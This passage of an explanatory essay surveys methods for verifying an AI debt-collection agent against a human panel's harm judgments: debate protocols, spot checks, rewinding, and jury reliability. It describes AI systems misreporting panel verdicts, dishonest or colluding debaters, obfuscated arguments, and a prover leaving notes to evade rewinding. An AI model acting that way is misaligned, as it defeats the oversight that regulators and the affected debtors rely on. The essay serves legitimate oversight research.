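Another approach keeps harm out of the formula. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) reverse the roles in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, so that people ask the questions and a solver answers them. Their tool, soid, translates a decision-making program into logic so that an investigator can ask what the program did, what it might have done in a different situation, and what it would necessarily have done.

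Their main example is a crash. A self-driving car enters an intersection without the right of way, having registered that another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight on and they collide. Three very different drivers could have done this: a reasonable one, a reckless one, and one that looks for chances to cause crashes. Asking for an explanation might not help, since the reasonable car and the crash-seeking car could give the same one. Two hypothetical questions separate them:

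| | Might a different turn signal have kept the car still? | Had it arrived first, with the other car not signalling, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Reckless | No | No |
| Crash-seeking | No | Yes |

When a car waits even though it arrived first, a human investigator may ask whether it is baiting the other car into crossing in front of it. The solver can answer such questions for a whole range of situations at once, while a test would cover only one. The investigator chooses the questions, decides when to stop, and judges how culpable the car is.

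This could let an investigator ask whether the agent would have offered the same plan if the debtor had made no spelling mistakes. If it would not, the debt panel has learned something important that it could not get from reading the message, which may look innocent.

The method can provide only limited guarantees. It covers what the program would have decided, but doesn't model how the surroundings would have reacted. Judson and colleagues tested it on a simulated car and a misapplied decision tree, and they acknowledge that this kind of analysis needs far more computation than testing. A language model that writes to debtors is much larger than either of those programs. They also intend soid for investigations after something has gone wrong, when nobody could have specified correct behaviour beforehand.

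### Whether a complete specification is impossible

*What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) presents a theorem that every specification of harm leaves a gap. The theorem might also seem to rule out deferring to the panel, because the panel's opinions, like harm itself, are outside the text of the specification.

The argument comes from information theory. Let O be the truth about harm and D the specification, both treated as random variables. The entropy of O is the amount of uncertainty about it, in bits. Textbooks write this as H(O), but H already stands for harm, so call it S(O). A message that is equally likely to be harmful or harmless has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information I(O; D) is the number of bits of that uncertainty that D removes. The claim is that whenever S(O) is above zero,

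I(O; D) < S(O)

Young says this follows directly from the data processing inequality and the "externality" of O, and that it holds however much data the system has and however good its learning algorithm is.

The data processing inequality says that processing information cannot add to it. If D depends on O only through some intermediate X, then I(O; D) ≤ I(O; X). A photocopy of a photograph cannot show more of a face than the photograph does. But this is "less than or equal to", which leaves room for a perfect copy. A strict inequality needs something more, and the definition of mutual information shows what. As *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) sets out,

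I(O; D) = S(O) − S(O | D)

where S(O | D) is the uncertainty that remains once D is known. It is zero when D completely determines O. So the strict inequality means precisely that the specification leaves something undetermined, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

Externality does not prove the strict inequality, which remains an assumption. If someone tosses a coin and writes the result on a piece of paper, the coin is external to the paper, but the paper carries all of the toss's one bit of entropy. One could define "external" so that no text ever determines an external thing, but then the impossibility is a premise. The inequality may well hold for harm in fact, because drafters miss cases and people disagree.

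Young suggests estimating the entropy of harm by measuring how much annotators disagree about ethical vignettes. This estimate can be high even when the verdict is certain. If the debt panel splits 8 to 7, the votes have an entropy of 0.997 bits, almost the maximum, but the majority verdict is on record.

A more promising argument concerns the size of the specification. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) measures this by the length of the shortest program that implements the specification, and mentions a conjecture that for many tasks this program would exceed a million lines. That would be far too long for anyone to check by eye, but it would not make the specification impossible. The clause that leaves the judgment of harm to the panel also takes only one line, however complicated harm is.

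Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, do derive a lower bound. In their model, a designer sends an agent a message of k bits about what the designer wants. The agent builds its objective from the message, then pursues that objective with great skill. Here the data processing inequality does real work, since it shows that k must be at least the mutual information between the designer's true preferences and the agent's objective. For the expected result to stay above a safety threshold v, that information must be at least

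(1/a) × D(v ‖ u)

The quantity a is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, and u is slightly above the value the designer would get if the agent pursued an objective unrelated to the designer's. D(v ‖ u), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two coins with biases v and u are, and it grows roughly with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. Most of the safe outcomes on any list will turn out to be unattainable, so the list has to be long, and the designer therefore has to multiply the divergence by 1/a.

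If, for illustration, a is one in a million, v is 0.5 and u is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so the debt panel would have to give at least 2.3 million verdicts, which would take over a million person-hours.

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about similar outcomes, which is clearly false of harm. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a second theorem that groups outcomes of equal value, and a becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that this barely helps if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That condition is plausible for their example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid, but less plausible for the debt agent, which can send a bland reminder at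 any time. The chance of reaching the group that contains such reminders is close to one, so the huge multiplier disappears. Their result also concerns objectives that score outcomes, which they distinguish from objectives that judge actions directly, as H judges messages. The bound is therefore a serious warning about some AI systems, but it does not show that a panel needs millions of verdicts to prevent a debt agent from doing harm.

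In their model, the designer also has to specify everything without knowing which outcomes will be attainable, which is why the list has to be so long. An agent that asks at run time can ask only about the options it has. If one option in a hundred is safe, an agent that asks about them one at a time needs about a hundred questions on average to find a safe one.

Asking at run time also closes Young's gap for the messages an agent sends, provided it asks about each one before sending it. The specification leaves the verdict on a message uncertain until the panel votes, and the vote removes that uncertainty. The gap remains for messages that nobody has asked about.

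This works if O is the panel's verdict. If O is harm itself, the panel's mistakes make some verdicts differ from O, and the data processing inequality then applies. An agent that learns about harm only through verdicts cannot learn more about it than the verdicts contain. Suppose that half of the messages are harmful and that the panel judges 90% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones correctly. Each verdict then carries 0.53 bits of the one bit the agent needs, and no proof based on the verdicts alone can recover the rest.

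## Checking a long claim with few human answers

The methods so far need either very many panel verdicts or assumptions about harm that may be wrong. An AI system that predicts the panel's verdicts could do most of the judging, but then someone has to check the AI system. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied the similar problem of how someone with little time can check the result of a long computation run by an untrusted machine.

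Suppose the regulator writes a review procedure for the debt agent. The reviewer simulates conversations with debtors, asks the panel to judge one message from each, and uses the verdicts to choose which debtors and topics to examine next. After 10,000 questions, the review ends in "pass" or "fail". Answering them all would take the panel 5,000 person-hours, as much as judging a day's messages. The lender instead runs the review with an AI system that predicts every panel verdict, and reports a pass. The regulator wants to confirm that result with a few hundred real verdicts.

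The regulator checks only that the review's rules lead to "pass" given the panel's answers, not that those answers are right. If the panel consistently overlooks some kind of harm, a correctly run review will miss it too, and checking the computation will not reveal it.

### How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true by answering the verifier's questions. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two socks, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man puts the socks behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks the friend whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can always tell, but if they are the same, the friend can only guess, and has about one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a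 row.

An interactive proof must have two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with a small probability.

The best-known theorem in the field, IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992, shows how far this goes. A verifier with a reasonable amount of time can check any computation that fits in a reasonable amount of memory, even one that would take longer than the age of the universe to run. The proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes

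f(x, y) = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)

The formula now also has a value when x and y are numbers other than 0 and 1. Suppose the prover claims that "x or y" is true for three of the four combinations of x and y. A simple protocol of this kind runs as follows:

1. The prover sends g(x) = x + 1, which should equal f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 7, and works out that g(7) = 8. The prover now has to show that f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) = 8.
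3. The prover sends h(y) = 7 − 6y, which should equal f(7, y). The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 8.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 12, and works out h(12) and f(7, 12) without help. Both are −65, so the verifier accepts.

If the prover had claimed four combinations, it would have needed a false g to pass step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false g almost certainly gives the wrong value at a random number, which leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. If the verifier chooses from a billion numbers, the prover's chance of escaping detection over the two rounds is at most about two in a billion. Four combinations are easy to check one by one, but a formula with 100 variables has more than 10^30, and this method checks the claim in only 100 rounds.

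Human judgment causes trouble in step 4. To a computer, a message is a string of 0s and 1s. But if the formula contains the harm predicate H, the verifier needs the value of H for, for example, a "message" whose first bit is 7 and whose second bit is 12. No such message exists, so the panel has nothing to judge. The prover could supply a number, but the verifier could not check it.

A theorem about interactive proofs relativises if it still holds when the prover and the verifier can both question the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a 2025 rule of thumb from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is because people can answer questions, but nobody can write a person's judgment as a formula and evaluate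 it at a chosen number. The rule has exceptions. If the lender only has to show that it added up the arrears correctly, no human judgment is involved and the older methods work.

### Why no method works for every review

As an unrealistic example, suppose the agent passes if the number of "harmful" verdicts among the 10,000 is even. An AI system that misreports a single verdict would then reverse the result. A regulator who checks 100 verdicts at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check all 10,000 to be sure of finding it.

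*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that this problem has no general solution. Its theorem concerns computations of t steps that can query a random oracle, a function whose outputs are random and independent. For some of these computations, the number of oracle queries the verifier makes must grow at least as fast as t. This holds even if the verifier can read a very long proof, run for far longer than t steps, and interact with the prover over many rounds, and even if the prover has limited computing power.

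A panel's verdicts follow patterns, unlike a random oracle's answers. People who condemn one threat will usually condemn a similar one, and a protocol might exploit that. But a proof could use such a pattern only if somebody stated it exactly, and an exact statement about which messages get the same verdict is an axiom about harm, with all the risks of axioms. Researchers have mostly either added a second AI system or restricted the kind of computation instead.

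### Two AI systems that dispute the result

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs little more effort than it takes to run the computation being checked, and the verifier needs much less.

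Call the debaters A and B. A reports that the debt agent passes its review, and B disputes it. They then proceed like this:

1. A writes down the complete state of the review at its halfway point, including any totals and the next question.
2. B names the half that contains a mistake.
3. They do the same with that half, then with half of that, until a single step remains.
4. The verifier checks this step. If it is a question to the panel, the verifier puts it to the real panel.

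If A's result is wrong, at every stage at least one half contains a mistake, and an honest B that has run the review can tell which half. If A's result is right and A answers honestly, A's answer will pass the check at whichever step B chooses. Checking a computation with a million steps takes about 20 rounds and at most one human verdict.

Theorem 5.1 of the paper gives the general result for a computation of T steps that uses an amount of memory S. The debaters need time proportional to T log T, the verifier needs time proportional to S log T, and the number of human answers stays the same however large T becomes.

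The verifier must read a snapshot of the memory in every round, which is a lot of reading if the review stores thousands of verdicts. In a variant with cross-examination, A writes out a full record of the review, B points to one entry, and the verifier reads only that entry and the few it depends on. The debaters and the verifier can also question separate copies of A that do not see one another's answers, so A cannot adapt its record to suit the question.

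Debate can handle even the absurd odd-or-even review, because B only needs to point to one false verdict. This is consistent with the theorem of Barbara and colleagues, which is about a single untrusted prover. Debate makes the strong assumption that one of the two debaters is honest. B has to know what the panel would say at any step and object when A gets it wrong. Chen and colleagues doubt that two AI systems will always be equally capable, or that one of them will be truthful. If A and B had similar training and both leaned towards lenient reviews, B would not object and the false pass would stand.

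As the intended safeguard, the developers train A and B on a game in which one wins only if the other loses, and people judge the disputed steps. Once the system is in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have no human judges, and the user trusts A's answer unless B objects. The guarantee for a deployed debt agent would therefore depend on how well B had learned to object.

### When human answers vary

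The protocol also assumes that the panel has one fixed answer to every question. Suppose A predicts that the panel will condemn a message by 8 votes to 7, but one member is in a better mood that day and the panel clears it. A then loses the debate, even though its prediction was about as good as it could have been.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a second protocol for this, which treats a human answer as random. Asked about a certain message, people might say "harmful" with probability 0.6. A now claims that the review would end in a pass with probability at least 2/3. A and B go through the review one step at a time, and at each question to a human they do the following:

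1. A states the probability p that the answer is "harmful".
2. A and B each pick a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point. If either of them picks at random, the result is random.
3. If the result is at most p, they continue as if the answer had been "harmful", and otherwise as if it had been "harmless".
4. B may stop the debate and dispute p. The verifier then collects many human answers to this one question. A loses if the share who say "harmful" is too far from p, and wins if it is close enough.

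If B never objects, the verifier accepts the result. The paper's example is a literature review on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw, and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would see a clear flaw. If B disputes that estimate, human raters look only at that study.

If A is dishonest, it could misstate every probability by too little for the verifier to notice, and these small errors could add up over thousands of steps. Theorem 6.2 therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz. This means that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of a pass changes by less than K × δ. When K is small, small errors have little effect on the probability of a pass.

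For a review that passes on one answer, K is about 1. For a majority vote over 10,000 answers, K depends on how close the vote is. If each answer is "harmless" with probability 0.9, K is between 2 and 3. If each answer is a coin toss, K is about 80, because a slight bias in every answer is enough to change the majority.

The number of human answers in a disputed step is "constant" in the sense that it does not depend on the length of the review. The paper gives a formula for it:

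r = 192 × d² × ln 100, where d is 150K rounded up

For K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million, all of them answers to the same question. If each answer took one person two minutes, the verifier would need about 663,000 person-hours, over 130 times what it would take to put the entire 10,000-question review to the full panel.

The number is so large because the verifier must estimate one probability to within about 1/1,200, and a poll's error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people polled. The formula also gives a somewhat larger number than necessary. With Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, about 3.3 million answers would be enough for the same step. A more sensitive review would need far more, since r grows with the square of K. For the majority vote over coin tosses, the printed formula gives about 127 billion.

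Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They recommend the constants in that version over the printed ones, so these totals apply only to the protocol as printed. Even after 19.9 million answers, the printed protocol is guaranteed only to accept a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. A regulator who wanted more confidence would have to run it several times.

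The theorem is still important because it shows that human effort need not grow with the length of a computation, even when people's answers vary. But for K = 1, it saves effort only in reviews that would otherwise put more than about 1.3 million questions to the full panel. For shorter reviews, the regulator would do better to ask the panel every question.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

In both protocols, B can rerun every step of the review. Rerunning every step is impossible if A argues for a hard claim by breaking it into smaller claims that B cannot settle either. A dishonest debater can then quickly produce an argument with a flaw that an honest opponent could not find in a reasonable time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

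Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 as a remedy. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each, and the prover chooses which to break down further. The estimator only has to give sensible probabilities, which is easier than locating the flaw, just as an experienced editor can distrust a manuscript before finding the error in it.

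The guarantee depends on a stability assumption, which is roughly that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims make little difference to the final answer. Several independent pieces of evidence for the same claim would provide this stability, since no single piece would then matter very much.

AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, points out that most real computations have at least one unstable point. For example, the debaters might misread the question at the start, which would make everything after that worthless. The theorems allow for unstable points but assume that everybody knows where they are, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, and the proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time. Prover-estimator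 debate is probably more a research direction than something a regulator could use soon.

### One AI system and random spot checks

Chen and colleagues consider only computations whose result stays the same despite a small fraction of wrong answers, instead of using the second AI system. A computation is ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result.

Suppose the review of the debt agent is 1%-robust and its true result is "fail". To report a pass, an AI system has to falsify more than 100 of the 10,000 verdicts. If the regulator checks one random verdict with the real panel, the chance of finding a false one is over 1%. With 200 random checks, the chance of finding at least one is about 87%.

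The regulator also needs to know that the AI system followed the rules of the review and did not make up its list of answers after seeing which ones the regulator would check. The most economical protocol in the paper handles this with cryptography:

1. The AI system runs the whole review and lists every question with its answer.
2. It sends the regulator a hash of the list, which is a short fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find a second list with the same fingerprint.
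3. It proves to the regulator that a list with this fingerprint leads to "pass" under the rules of the review.
4. The regulator picks 2/ε entries at random. The AI system reveals them, along with evidence that they belong to the fingerprint.
5. The regulator puts those questions to the panel and accepts if every answer matches.

Step 3 takes the listed answers as given and involves no human judgment, so it can use the older, non-relativising methods. People are needed only in step 5.

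At ε = 1%, the regulator needs 200 verdicts, which take 100 person-hours instead of 5,000. A review with ten million questions would also need 200. At ε = 0.1%, the regulator needs 2,000. The theorem guarantees only that a false claim gets through with probability at most 1/2, though the spot checks alone lower that probability to about 13%. Lowering it to one in a million at ε = 1% would take about 1,375 verdicts. The paper's protocols that do not rely on cryptography also need a number of verdicts roughly proportional to 1/ε, but that number also grows with how many layers of questions depend on earlier answers.

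These figures are far better than 19.9 million, but they depend on a different assumption. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural when the oracle is human, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers means little. That seems right for totals. Suppose an agent fails if at least 500 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and the true number is 510. The AI system has to hide only 11 harmful verdicts, and 200 spot checks miss all of them about 80% of the time. The regulator then passes an agent that should have narrowly failed.

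Assuming robustness seems less right for reviews in which early answers determine later questions. An early verdict might decide whether a certain debtor counts as vulnerable, and so which 3,000 questions come next. One false answer there can change everything after it. The definition of robustness accounts for this by requiring anyone who changes an answer to also work out which questions would have followed from it. Such a review may therefore not be robust at any useful level.

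The regulator could ask the real panel the few questions at the forks and spot-check the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people, but they leave a general theory of how to make tasks robust as an open problem.

Another difficulty is that an honest AI system can fail the check. The protocol assumes that the prover can consult the oracle, so its list contains exactly the panel's answers. A real system would have to predict them. If its predictions were right 99% of the time, all 200 spot checks would match with a probability of only 13%, so the regulator would usually reject a true claim.

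The regulator could tolerate a few mismatches, but only if the AI system's error rate is well below the level of robustness. Suppose the system gets 0.2% of verdicts wrong, and the review is still 1%-robust. If the regulator checks 1,000 verdicts and allows up to five mismatches, an honest system fails about 2% of the time and a false claim gets through at most about 7% of the time. If the system's error rate were close to 1%, no reasonable number of checks would separate honest mistakes from cheating.

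Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that needs only one oracle question, however long the computation. It doesn't require robustness, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, meaning a formula built from additions and a limited number of multiplications. The verifier asks for the polynomial's value at one random point, which is almost never a real message, so the protocol isn't useful for questioning a panel. It could work for a finished database of past verdicts, which a standard method can extend to a polynomial.

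### Rewinding the AI system

The fingerprint stops the AI system from changing its answers once it sees the regulator's questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) achieves the same by resetting the AI system, which is possible because it is software. The verifier saves a snapshot of the system just after it has fixed its list of answers, and restores that snapshot before every question. The system then has no memory of the other questions, so its answers cannot depend on them.

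The number of human answers is still proportional to 1/ε, but the protocol needs no cryptography, which may be a bigger advantage than it used to be. Guan and colleagues point to recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. If those results hold, they also give a faster algorithm for the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on. Neither result is an attack on hash functions, but a regulator might prefer a guarantee that does not depend on cryptography that AI systems could later break.

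When the verifier rewinds the AI system, the guarantee holds only if the system cannot leave itself a note somewhere that the verifier does not restore, such as a file on another machine. The verifier therefore has to control everything the system can write to, which is harder for an agent with internet access than for a model on an isolated computer.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with a small image classifier in place of the human. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and checks whether most of the guesses match a proposed digit. For computations involving 256 to about 67 million guesses, the verifier needed between 74 and 80 guesses from the classifier, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result.

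The number of answers was low largely because of the task. The median robustness was about 0.3, so a false result required nearly a third of the answers to be wrong, and the researchers had selected 50 images for which the computation was fairly robust. At a robustness of 0.01 and the same tiny risk of error, their formula gives about 2,800 answers. The AI system also took about 60 times as long as running the largest computations directly, though that ratio would fall if each answer took longer to produce, as human answers do.

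Guan and colleagues also acknowledge that their test did not need a prover. Anyone could find the majority answer by sampling about as many guesses and counting. A regulator who only wants to know what share of the debt agent's messages are harmful could do the same. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers, such as using them to choose later questions. But a few wrong answers are also most likely to affect the result in those computations, so it is unclear how many real reviews are both complicated enough to need the protocol and robust enough for it to work. Chen and colleagues list this as a question for future experiments.

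### Whether the lender can publish a certificate

A lender would probably like to do all this once and publish a certificate that anyone can check later by a fixed procedure. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework also calls for proofs that outsiders can audit. A theorem in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) largely rules this out for computations that rely on an oracle, even robust ones. If the check uses no fresh randomness, and any random string the parties share in advance is much shorter than the input, the number of oracle questions in the check has to grow in step with the number in the computation.

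The argument is that a fixed procedure always checks the same entries for a given certificate. A certificate of any length can therefore be correct in those entries, false in all the others, and still pass every time.

The theorem does not apply to auditors who make their own random choices. The lender could publish the complete list of 10,000 questions and answers. An auditor could confirm by computer that the list follows the rules and leads to "pass", then pick 200 entries at random and put those questions to the panel. But each auditor who does not trust the previous one has to pick new entries, and the panel has to answer another 200 questions.

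## Errors by the panel and by models that predict it

Even a review that passes every spot check relies on the panel's verdicts, which may be wrong. If one member misreads a message late in the day, the error is random, and the other fourteen will probably outvote them. If none of the fifteen has ever been in debt, and they all miss how a certain phrase sounds to someone in debt, the error is systematic, and asking the same people again will produce the same wrong answer.

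### What a majority vote can correct

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, describes how well voting removes random errors. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Each has the same probability of being right, which is above 1/2, and their errors are independent. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right rises and approaches 1.

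If each member of the debt panel is right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least 8 of the 15 are:

P(majority right) = sum over k = 8, …, 15 of C(15, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(15 − k) ≈ 0.95

Here C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 15. If each member is wrong 30% of the time, the majority of 15 is wrong only 5% of the time, and the majority of 101 would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes. But when members are wrong more often than right, voting makes the panel less accurate than its members. If each member is right only 30% of the time, the majority of 15 is right 5% of the time.

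Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose 80% of messages are straightforward, and each member judges those correctly 85% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, perhaps because the harm depends on something about debt that few people know, and each member judges only 10% of those correctly. Each member is still right on 70% of all messages. But the majority is right about almost every straightforward message and almost no misleading one, so its accuracy is 80% instead of the 95% it would reach if errors were independent. Having a hundred times as many members would not improve it. On the misleading messages, the majority is right about once in 30,000, far less often than a single member, who is right one time in ten.

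Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. In the example, the members are competent over all messages but their errors cluster, while within the misleading messages their errors are independent but they are right no more than half the time. Condorcet's optimism about large groups is controversial for reasons like this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* mentions rival theorems on which even enormous groups stay fallible.

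### How reliable juries are

Courts have the longest record of groups judging individual cases. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) used data from more than 300 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. Before the jury gave its verdict, the judge recorded how he or she would have decided. Judge and jury agreed in over 70% of cases, a rate similar to that in a well-known study of 1950s trials.

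That is less impressive than it sounds. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, put the agreement rate at 77% once hung juries were left out, and calculated that judges and juries who convicted equally often but decided at random would have agreed 62% of the time. Spencer then estimated how often juries are right, even though nobody knows the correct verdicts. Suppose judge and jury are each right with probability p and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

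agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 77% gives p = 87% or p = 13%, and agreement alone cannot rule out the lower value. Spencer argues that 87% is probably too high. Judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so one convincing liar can mislead both, and their shared mistake then counts as agreement. If this dependence accounts for ten percentage points of the agreement, p falls from 87% to 79%.

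Under a more detailed model with stronger assumptions, juries acquitted an estimated 14% of guilty defendants and convicted 25% of those who were not guilty. A debt panel with the same error rates would clear about one harmful message in seven. The comparison is rough, since contested trials are probably harder to judge than most messages about debt, and the trials were not a random sample even of those four courts. Some of the disagreement between judges and juries may not reflect error. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complicated evidence or law explained it, and concluded that judges needed less proof to convict. Two panels could likewise understand a message in the same way but differ about how much distress amounts to harm.

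A jury's verdict can also hide how divided its members are. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans asked nearly 3,500 jurors in felony cases how they would have voted if the decision had been theirs alone. Over a third said they would have voted against their jury's verdict. If the lender records only verdicts, it won't know how many members disagreed.

The panel must also be consistent, since a solver relies on its consistency. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) reports an online experiment that gave participants new pseudonyms between rounds, so that a jury could meet again on a similar case without its members recognising one another. Juries were as consistent as individuals. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, they matched their earlier decision about 63% of the time, compared with 46% for groups whose votes the researchers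 pooled without discussion.

Hu and colleagues found that part of the consistency in those figures came from group polarisation, in which discussion strengthens whatever view most members held at the start. If that view is wrong, discussion makes the panel wrong more consistently, so the figures favour deliberation less than they seem to. The lender therefore has to choose between separate votes, whose errors are more independent, as the jury theorem requires, and discussion, which gives the steadier answers that a solver needs.

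### When panel members consult an AI system

Panel members will probably want help with difficult messages, and an AI system is the obvious source. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge answers from a system they know is usually right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after questioning a chatbot. When the researchers asked the chatbot directly, it answered three of the four questions correctly, so the participants would have done better to copy its answers. Half of them had first read its arguments for both answers, which did not raise their accuracy overall but helped on the questions that the chatbot got wrong.

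In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions. For each question, they read an AI system's answer and then had about 20 minutes to research it online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by the same system. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, compared with 75% for the system itself. After their research, participants were more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong, including those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who has read a wrong answer can usually find a web page that supports part of it.

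Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment. With only ten people, this is weak evidence that a shared adviser makes people's errors more alike. That would be a serious problem for a panel. If fifteen people are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time. This falls to 75% if they all follow the same system and that system is right 75% of the time.

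These experiments used OpenAI models from 2023. A current model would make fewer mistakes on such questions, but people might then trust it more and catch even fewer of the mistakes that remain. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that their results cover only the simple forms of help they tried and provide little evidence about oversight in general. A lender can easily reduce the risk by having panel members record a vote before they see any AI system's opinion.

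### Putting a limit on the panel's mistakes

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) present a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and learns, through debate, to give correct answers. They explicitly assume "good human input", meaning that the human judgments used in training reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions the judges will face. Random errors should average out during training, so Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic ones. They suggest testing judges on subjects such as mathematics, where somebody can check the answers, but note that good results there may not carry over to other subjects.

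They also limit their argument to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude value judgments. Deciding what counts as harm is at least partly a value judgment, so a debt panel would have to make the kind of judgment they exclude.

In a later proposal, researchers at AISI turned the assumption into a number. They suppose that human judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions those are. A distribution here is a description of how often each kind of question comes up. For the debt panel, with V for its verdict and H for harm itself, the assumption is:

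Pr[ V(m, c) ≠ H(m, c) ] ≤ ε, when m and c are drawn from μ

Chen and colleagues used ε for the share of answers that an AI system could misreport without changing a result. Here the panel itself is wrong, even if the AI systems report every verdict faithfully.

The researchers then change the rules of debate so that a claim has to survive such errors. Debater A argues that a message is harmless, and debater B argues that it is not. B first chooses a set of questions covering at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches a question in that set, B may replace the panel's answer with any other. If A still wins, its argument does not depend on the panel being right about any particular fraction ε of questions. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, A can win exactly when such an argument exists. The researchers are less sure what happens with realistic debaters.

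B's set is far too large to write down, so the verifier saves a copy of B at the start. For each question that comes up, it has the copy classify the question as inside or outside the set, then resets the copy. The verifier also draws random questions from μ to check that the copy doesn't place too many of them in the set.

This protection can severely restrict what the agent is able to do. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that B can use its whole allowance on the topic under discussion. Suppose that one debtor in 500 depends on electrical medical equipment at home, and that questions about these debtors make up 0.2% of μ. With ε at 1%, B can overwrite all the panel's verdicts about them. A would then have to show that a message to one of them is harmless without using any of those verdicts, which may not be possible. The agent would have to leave these debtors to human staff. That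 is perhaps the right result for them, but B could also overwrite the verdicts about any other small group.

The choice of μ matters at least as much as the choice of ε. One obvious choice for μ is the distribution of messages that human debt collectors have sent. Suppose the panel is wrong about 1% of those, mostly messages that exploit subtle features of the recipient's state of mind. Human collectors rarely write such messages, but an agent that has learned what gets people to pay might write little else, like the agent that noticed which debtor agrees to more on Friday nights. If 60% of the agent's messages are ones the panel misjudges, the panel's error rate on the agent is 60%, even though its error rate on human collectors is still 1%.

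If no kind of message is more than K times as common in the agent's output as in the ordinary distribution μ, the panel's error rate on the agent's output is at most K × ε. With ε at 1%, this bound is 5% when K is 5, but it rises to an uninformative 100% when K is 100. The lender can easily observe what the agent sends, but describing μ well enough to calculate K is much harder.

### Whether anyone can measure the error rate

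The same commenter asked how anyone could confirm a value of ε by experiment. To find out how often the panel is wrong about harm, the lender would need messages with correct answers, and if it had a source of correct answers, it wouldn't need the panel.

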